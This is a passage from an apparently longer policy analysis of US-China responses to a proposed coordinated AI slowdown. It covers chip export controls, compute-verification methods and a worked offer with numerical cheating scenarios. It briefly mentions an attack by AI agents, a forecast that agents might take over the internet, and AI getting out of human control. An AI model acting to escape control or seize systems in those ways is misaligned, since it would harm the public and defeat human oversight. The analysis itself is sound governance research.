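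Guo seems to dismiss warnings about AI in the English version of his remarks, but the Chinese is less clear. A headline for the remarks, listed beside a later news item in 每经网's *外交部：人工智能的发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (2026), refers to spreading "threat narratives". This could just as well mean talk of China as a threat, which would fit the question he was answering. Other Chinese officials took the risks of AI seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage them.

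*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) made the official reaction look broader and angrier than it was. Citing the Global Times, it reported that the commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". But the ministry was almost certainly not talking about Amodei. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) places the ministry's statement a few days before the essay. The ministry was rejecting an accusation, just made by the FBI and two other American agencies, that Chinese developers were distilling American models. The Associated Press account carried by ABC News also connects the ministry's remarks to distillation.

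### Containment, profit and exaggerated danger

The Global Times was much harsher than the Foreign Ministry. In an editorial, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. The newspaper also interviewed Chinese researchers, who made several different arguments. It chose whom to quote, so its articles are poor evidence of what Chinese experts generally believed.

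The charge of containment had the best support, because Amodei had stated that aim himself in print. Eisenhower had recorded a similar thought only in his diary. Even in the passage on safety research, Amodei assured readers that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead.

His wish to stay ahead does not show that he was pretending to fear AI. Someone who believed that AI might escape human control, and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, could have written the same essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Governments often put pressure on a country they want to bargain with, so this is not strictly a contradiction, but the example above shows why the bargain was unattractive to China.

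The editorial also overstated its case. Amodei's third step required China's participation, so he was hardly trying to exclude it from governance altogether. The newspaper itself warned that leaving China out of global innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI, a danger close to the one Amodei described.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the newspaper that a leading country wants everyone else to slow down once its lead becomes hard to keep. He was describing the freeze effect. Unlike the Soviet diplomats of 1954, Ma could make the argument comfortably because the gap in AI was small. He presented American anxiety as a compliment to Chinese firms.

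Other researchers stressed Anthropic's financial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic was losing ground to cheap Chinese models that anyone could download, and would benefit from restrictions on them. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, said a company becomes more valuable once people think national security depends on it. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, which it did in November. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya also accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

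These motives are plausible, but they don't show that Amodei was insincere, since a sincere executive would also profit from limits on competitors. Ma's prediction that no company would actually slow down is easier to test. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that Anthropic later announced steps to slow down, including a 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors. Two weeks is a short wait, but the announcement suggests Ma was not entirely right.

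Liu also argued that technology companies have reasons to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is, but he said that people should take long-term risks seriously. The attack by AI agents described in the essay had happened, and METR, an outside evaluation group, had investigated it. The essay's forecast that similar agents might take over the internet within a year was Amodei's own guess. A reader could reasonably accept that the attack happened and still doubt the forecast.

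Qi's article went furthest, quoting experts who believed that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to were both trying to contain China. Dulles reasoned similarly when he saw a threat in both a larger and a smaller Soviet army. If supporting a slowdown and opposing it both count as proof of hostility, nothing an American could say about a slowdown would count as evidence against hostility. But the experts did have some evidence for their view. Amodei wanted a wider lead, Johnson wanted to keep America's edge, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was important to stay ahead of China.

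### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments were preparing to talk while this argument went on. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported on 21 September that their officials had discussed AI during trade consultations in the United States (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described this as the first AI dialogue held under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but the ministry's spokesman gave no details of the discussion. American and Chinese officials had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

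Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that on 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither side agreed to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

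The channel was easier to accept than a slowdown because it threatened neither country's position. China did not have to preserve an American lead or open its laboratories, and the United States did not have to sell China chips. An official can want their country to lead in AI and still want to hear quickly when the other side has an accident. Bessent, for example, had spoken of staying ahead of China and also promoted the channel.

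In mid-November the arrangement was still vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would report or how they would respond to an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but the Chinese summary of the agreement mentioned neither. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government might mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

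The November round may have been postponed, or the officials may have met privately. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. A week later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the round as planned for November. Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which was close to what Bessent wanted. By 8 December, neither government appears to have announced that the officials had met, or any result.

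### The milder reply in December

On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should not pause alone. He would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely but said "we should try".

Two days later, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Spokeswoman Mao Ning did not say yes or no, and she did not accuse anyone of fear-mongering. According to the English version of the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026* (2026), she said that China had noted the remarks, called for well-judged regulation and prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and supported practical cooperation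 at the United Nations and other multilateral forums.

The change of tone suggests that Chinese officials respond better to a call for mutual restraint than to a plan for widening the American lead, as one would expect if the terms of an offer matter. But the questions also differed. In September the reporter mentioned a supposed Chinese threat, which invited a rebuke, while in December the reporter asked only about a joint slowdown. Xi's visit had also improved relations in the meantime.

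Amodei's views had changed less than the ministry's tone. In June, Anthropic had said that a pause would depend on China and on verification. In December, AsiaOne reports, Amodei still thought it more realistic than such a pause for democracies to constrain China with export and security measures, and for China to limit its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party.

Mild statements were also normal for the ministry. The news item from 8 December is listed beside four earlier ones about the ministry's remarks on AI. Of the five headlines, only the one from 14 September is sharp, and the one from 9 September reports a call for more cooperation between China and the United States. Suppose the ministry would answer mildly 80 percent of the time if China had no interest in a joint slowdown, and 95 percent of the time if it did. An observer who put the chance of real interest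 at 20 percent should raise it to only about 23 percent after hearing Mao.

### The H20 chip

In 2025 the United States had relaxed a restriction on China, and Chinese officials were suspicious of that too. Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, limiting its performance to meet American export rules. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April and decided in July to allow it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

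On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden controls that would let someone track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied this, but Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the chip.

The regulator's suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed that exported AI chips carry a way to check their location, but nobody had shown publicly that the H20 contained such a feature. The episode is only partly evidence of distrust, because China also had a commercial reason to turn the chips away. Orders that Nvidia lost could go to Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei.

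The H20 sales show how a concession can look like a trap. A Chinese company that built its systems around the chip would depend on a supplier that Washington had already cut off once that year. Lutnick had also said that the sales were meant to keep Chinese buyers dependent. He was reassuring Americans who thought he was giving too much away, but his remark gave the Chinese a reason to refuse.

### Washington and China's own proposals

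China had its own proposals. While Amodei's essay was circulating, Xi announced an open-source AI community for BRICS members at the group's summit in New Delhi, and offered to help developing countries benefit from the technology. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

The Trump administration was not interested in global AI governance of this kind. Its AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's speech, called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. His objection was to a general approach to governance, so it is weak evidence of prejudice against Chinese ideas. In 2024, under President Joe Biden,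 the United States had co-sponsored a Chinese-led UN resolution on helping other countries develop AI.

American officials had practical reasons for caution. Chinese firms were strong in open models, so a programme to distribute them would also spread Chinese technology and influence. The United States had the strongest AI companies, but at the United Nations it would have been one member among many. As in the dispute over the Baruch Plan, each side favoured the arrangement that suited it. China preferred openness and the United Nations, while Amodei preferred limits that American companies and their allies would design first.

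### Where the parallel with the 1950s holds and where it fails

The parallel with the 1950s is closest in the terms of the offers. Amodei's plan, like the atomic pool, would have improved the leader's relative position if both sides had accepted it. Chinese commentators had good reason to notice this, just as Soviet officials had good reason to doubt that Open Skies would serve them as well as it served the Americans. In both periods the rival also responded with a general principle that appealed to other countries but committed the rival itself to little.

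The comparison with Eisenhower's offers is weakest on who was speaking. Eisenhower could have handed over uranium or opened American airspace, while Amodei could slow down only his own company, and he was addressing American firms and officials at least as much as China. The president opposed the main idea of Amodei's essay, so it makes little sense to call it a propaganda offer from Washington. A Chinese official could reasonably treat the essay as evidence of what influential Americans wanted, but not as an offer to accept or refuse.

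In 1955 the Soviet Union was more secretive than the United States, and inspection would have exposed its weakness. In 2026, by contrast, leading Chinese developers published models for anyone to download, while the top American companies kept theirs private. But a published model does not show how many chips a country has or how its armed forces use them, so inspectors in data centres could still expose a great deal about China.

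In 2026 the United States could also slow China without its consent by restricting its supply of advanced chips, at least until Chinese factories caught up. Eisenhower could not stop the Soviet Union from making plutonium, so any limit on Soviet production needed Moscow's agreement. The better the chip controls worked, the less reason Washington had to offer terms that Beijing could accept.

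## What would make an AI leader's offer more credible

American officials could change the terms of an offer more easily than they could change what Chinese officials thought of their motives. The terms of an AI agreement might address any one of the Soviet reasons for refusing Eisenhower's offers. Most of these terms would require the leading power to give something up, and a few conflict with each other.

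### Limits that would let the rival catch up

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the rival has 2, and that each would double its stock every year if nothing stopped it. Different limits would leave them in very different positions after two years:

| Limit | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 8 | 5 to 1 |
| Both grow by 10 percent a year | 12.1 | 2.4 | 5 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 10 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 to 1 |
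| Common ceiling of 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 to 1 |

Equal percentage growth would keep the ratio at 5 to 1, even though it sounds fair. A common ceiling of 10 would stop the leader from adding chips now but would not stop the rival until it caught up, in about two years and four months. A ceiling of 6 would bring them level in about nineteen months, but the leader would first have to give up 40 percent of its compute.

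The leader could easily accept equal growth, so the rival has good reason to be wary of it. The leader would almost certainly refuse the ceiling of 6, because American companies would have to switch off chips they had paid for while a country they distrusted caught up. A leader that fears unchecked AI more than it fears equality might conceivably accept a ceiling of 10. But the rival would gain from that ceiling only if it could get more chips. If export controls held the rival at 2, the ceiling would preserve the American lead.

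The leader can make a more generous offer if the limit applies to how the chips are used. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the rival has 2, and each may use 1 unit for research into more capable AI. They can then do research on the same scale, and the leader still has 9 units for serving customers and other work, while the rival has 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar calculation using his estimate that the United States has 9 times as much compute as China. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over.

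The cap would have to be a fixed amount. If both sides instead limited research to 15 percent of their compute, the leader could use 1.5 units and the rival 0.3, and the ratio would be 5 to 1 again.

Even with a fixed cap, the rival would start with weaker models and have far fewer chips for running AI in its economy and armed forces. American critics would object for the opposite reason. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anyone who believes this would consider a limit that lets China catch up dangerous because it removes the freeze effect. No formula can satisfy both sides if the leader insists on staying ahead and the rival refuses to stay behind, though a short agreement might let each expect to do well once it ends.

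### Chip controls as a threat and as a payment

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. One reason, according to another essay in Lawfare, is that the country that came second might be annihilated in a war against an opponent whose AI had made it militarily unassailable.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", describes a swap in which Washington would presumably stop holding back China's AI industry if Beijing agreed to pace itself.

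Whether such a threat undoes the assurance depends on what China expects after it agrees. Suppose throttling would do China 10 units of harm. If China sees a 90 percent chance of throttling after a refusal and an 80 percent chance after an agreement, agreeing reduces its expected harm by only 1 unit. If agreeing would lower the chance to 20 percent, it would reduce the expected harm by 7 units. A harsher threat achieves little while China expects throttling either way, so Washington would do better to make its promise of relief more believable.

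American conduct in 2026 gave China little reason to expect looser export controls. Amodei's second essay again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department made what Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. Among other things, it closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in data centres abroad.

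The two presidents still agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how this would work. Tighter controls evidently do not rule out every agreement, but a statement of principle is so easy to make that it provides almost no evidence about whether China would accept a slowdown under the same conditions.

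There is still a good case for keeping the controls until China agrees to something in return. They protect a leader that slows down first, and a government that has already lifted them has less to bargain with. Rhodium estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than China in 2030 under lenient and strict policies:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
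|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls would more than triple the American advantage if Chinese chipmakers struggled, but would raise it by only about two-thirds if they did well. The controls may therefore be worth more in a negotiation now than after several years of Chinese investment.

Lifting chip export controls carries its own risk, because the United States cannot recall chips that have reached China. In Rhodium's lenient scenario, Chinese firms instead rent compute from American cloud companies. This protects the United States, which can cut off the service, but leaves China with the kind of dependence that made its officials suspicious of the H20 chip. Delivering chips in small instalments would divide the risk more evenly between the two countries.

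### Checking compliance without exposing the rival

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

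This ceiling is fixed and low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the permitted amount by Scher and colleagues' figures. Developers in both countries would have to stop well short of what they could do, and the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train larger models. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

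The plan is much weaker against the exposure effect. The coalition would find existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, then track new chips and monitor how people used them. It would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer, and have investigators interview researchers to enforce the restrictions. The United States and China could each check the other independently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures might leak sensitive information.

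China would have a particular reason to hide its chips, because some were smuggled in and a complete declaration could show American officials which routes to close. The leader could promise not to punish anyone over chips that China declares. Without that promise, a more honest declaration would do China more harm.

Other researchers have looked for checks that reveal less. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors, divide the methods into those based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and say they vary in maturity. The main proposals compare as follows:

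| Method | What the operator declares | What others check | What stays hidden | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited compute reports | How much compute goes to each use | Auditors compare the report with computer logs | Models and, from the public, the logs | Could start soon, but the basic version is easy to cheat |
| Inspectors on site | Where the chips are and what they do | Inspectors examine hardware and records and question staff | Little | Closest to ready |
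| Sampled recomputation | A record of each job | A trusted computer repeats a random sample | Models and data | Not ready |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A claim about each job | Anyone can check a mathematical proof of the claim | Models and data | Not ready |
| Chip tracking | The number and location of chips | Analysts compare sales records, power use and satellite images | Models, but not chip stocks | Partly ready |

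Sampled recomputation shows how a check can confirm compliance without revealing a model:

1. For every job, the data centre records a digital fingerprint of the model, the input and the output. The fingerprint would show if someone later changed a file, but it does not reveal what the file contains.
2. Inspectors choose some of the jobs at random.
3. A sealed computer that both sides trust repeats those jobs and reports only whether the results match.

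If 1 percent of the job records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. This is true whether there are a hundred thousand jobs or a billion, so inspectors can check a huge data centre while looking at very little of its work. A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less, because the operator could prove that a job followed the rules without letting anyone rerun it.

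These methods suit some limits better than others. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes checking that chips run only permitted models from checking that a training run stays within a limit. The second check is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

Neither method can detect jobs run on undeclared chips, so someone still has to count the chips. The remedies for the two effects therefore conflict. A company could report that 15 percent of its compute went to research without revealing its total compute, but a percentage limit preserves the leader's advantage. A fixed cap avoids this, but inspectors cannot enforce it unless they know roughly how many chips each side has.

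Errors in the checks would also favour the leader. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, wants companies to report regularly how they use their compute and let outside auditors verify the reports (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, say that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If each side could therefore hide 6 percent of its compute, a leader with 10 units could secretly add 0.6 units to its research, while a rival with 2 units could add only 0.12. The leader would need to accept closer inspection than the rival for the risk to be equal.

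The verification methods that were ready at the end of 2026 were the ones that exposed the most information. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside laboratory and data-centre staff could make unapproved training extremely hard to hide. That may well be true, but the inspectors would also learn a great deal about other things. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. A leader with 10 units of compute would then idle five times as much as a rival with 2. Better verification would therefore reduce how much compute the leader has to idle under an agreement, and would also make the agreement safer for the rival.

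### What a six-week delay tells a rival

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety work.

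Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers would keep working during the delay, and in January they could train a better model than they would have trained in November.

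The effect looks small beside other proposals:

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year until AI research accelerates sharply |

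*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the figures for waiting periods, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the one for the cap. The estimates use different end points and are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the other estimates come from the project itself. All of them forecast something that has never happened. Still, the gap between a few days and a year is probably too large to be an artifact of the model.

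Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about its length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

A rival should draw only a weak conclusion from the training delay. Some of its benefits would appeal equally to a company that wanted to contain China. Anthropic used part of the time to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Parrack argues that better security would protect the American lead, which China could otherwise erase by stealing models. Investors also did not treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though the delay may not have caused the rise, since the company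 had been public for only eleven days and the stock was volatile.

Outsiders also had trouble interpreting the announced pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. Audited compute reports would settle such questions far better than trusting whistleblowers to come forward.

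Suppose a Chinese analyst sees a 20 percent chance that Anthropic would accept real limits on itself. Suppose also that a company willing to accept them has a 90 percent chance of announcing such a delay, and an unwilling company has a 60 percent chance. If Anthropic announces one, the analyst's estimate should rise to about 27 percent. Moving 100 employees might justify a slightly higher estimate.

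Even if outsiders could be certain about Anthropic, they would learn little about the United States. Anthropic and its American competitors were only months apart. If one paused, the delay could be expensive for that company, but another could keep the country's lead almost intact.

A government could take a more informative step by capping research compute at all its companies. Larsen and Dean give an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute that it uses to improve its models from 64 percent to 19 percent, and uses most of the difference to serve customers. An insincere government would be reluctant to impose such a cap. But the government might give up less than it appears to. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal. This makes it easier for the leader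 to go first, but it also makes the step a little less convincing.

Lifland favours a full pause in AI research, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then an intense effort to negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Vice-President JD Vance raised the obvious objection, that China might not pause too, in an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause of a month or two, with a published end date, would require much less sacrifice, but imitating it would still require far more than imitating Anthropic's delay.

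### Private drafts and shared authorship

The channel for reporting AI incidents began as a private proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The US kept chip controls out of the talks, and Bessent described the proposal as a means of communication rather than a treaty. The governments announced the channel six days later.

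It was a modest agreement, and Xi's visit had given both sides a deadline. But it shows that an offer can go further when the country making it keeps it separate from any plan to widen its lead. Keeping the two separate was easy with an alert system. In talks about a slowdown, China would immediately ask about the controls, and an American refusal to discuss them would give China a reason to distrust the offer.

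A neutral sponsor could reduce reactive devaluation, but the two governments disagree about who would count as neutral. China prefers the United Nations. Kratsios, the American science adviser, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Washington might accept a single host country or a group of scientists more readily than a new international body.

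Joint drafting may work better than finding a sponsor. An official who has helped to write a verification rule knows what it means and has less reason to suspect a trap. It also tests whether the leader will change its terms. The paper by Shih and colleagues shows that Chinese and Western researchers can at least agree on what the options are. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution stresses in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that Beijing's official approval matters a great deal, which no academic paper can provide.

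Some specialists think talks about limits are premature however the two sides conduct them. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* makes a related criticism of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who hoped for agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. If this means that China would give up more, Chinese negotiators would recognise the freeze effect immediately.

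However, a secret offer is weaker evidence of the leader's intentions than a public commitment, because the leader can withdraw it without embarrassment. The leader could get the advantages of both by discussing the terms in private and then taking its first step in public, before the rival has to do anything.

### A worked offer

An offer that put these answers together might look like this, with the leader again holding 10 units of compute and the rival 2:

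1. For one year, neither side uses more than 1 unit for research into more capable AI.
2. The leader's government imposes the cap on its own companies three months before the rival has to follow.
3. Inspectors from both countries count the chips in large data centres and check how people use them. Models stay in the building, and neither side punishes anyone over chips that the other declares.
4. The leader adds no new chip controls. At the start it ships 1 unit of chips to a third country, which hands them to the rival after a year if the inspectors confirm that it has complied.
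5. Experts from both countries draft the text in private, and the governments announce it together.

We can illustrate what each side risks by assuming that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute. This is close to Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. We also assume that 1 unit of compute produces 5 points of progress a year and that the leader starts 6 points ahead.

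The cap keeps the lead at 6 points, and the chips held in the third country would raise the rival's stock to 3 units. Those chips weaken the freeze effect but don't remove it, because the rival still spends the year in second place. On compute alone, the deal would still be good for the rival. Without it, the leader would be nearly 13 points ahead after a year if both sides spent 60 percent of their compute on research.

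Chinese leaders might not believe that forecast. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, found that the best Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones from about 15 percent to about 3 percent during 2026, despite having much less compute. A rival that is catching up anyway gains little from a pause unless it fears losing control of AI. This is the most serious weakness in the offer, and better verification would not fix it.

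The leader's early start is a reasonably good response to the charge that its offer is only talk. During three months under the cap, before the rival did anything, it would lose about 1.8 points of progress, almost a third of its lead. The chips in the third country make its promise more believable, because the leader cannot simply decide to keep them. Joint drafting removes most of the publicity motive, though each government would still tell its own public that it had won.

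A remaining problem is that the inspectors would learn how many chips each side had in its large data centres, though satellites can already see many of those buildings. The rival would also have more to fear from cheating than the leader would. If the leader secretly used all 10 units for research, it would finish the year almost 17 points ahead, so the inspectors would have to watch the leader's data centres more closely than the rival's.

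Cheating by the rival would do less damage, because it has fewer chips to misuse:

| What the rival does | Its research compute | Its progress in a year | Leader's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the cap | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Uses all its known chips | 2 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| Also uses 1 hidden unit | 3 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Also uses 4 hidden units | 6 | 12.2 | −1.2 |

The rival would need about 2.8 hidden units to overtake the leader within the year, which is more than its entire known stock. Inspectors would not have to find every chip, so the agreement could leave out some small military sites, which would make it easier for both countries to accept. If the rival used all its known chips for research and nobody noticed for a year, the leader would lose about 2 points, which it could win back in roughly five months by returning to full speed.

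That recovery depends on steady progress. If AI systems begin to build their successors without human help, whoever reaches that point first might gain a permanent lead, and a lead of 2 points could matter far more than it does in the example. Rhodium treats this possibility as the main unanswered question in the American debate over chip controls. A leader that took it seriously would want a shorter agreement, with inspections every few weeks and the right to leave as soon as it found a breach.
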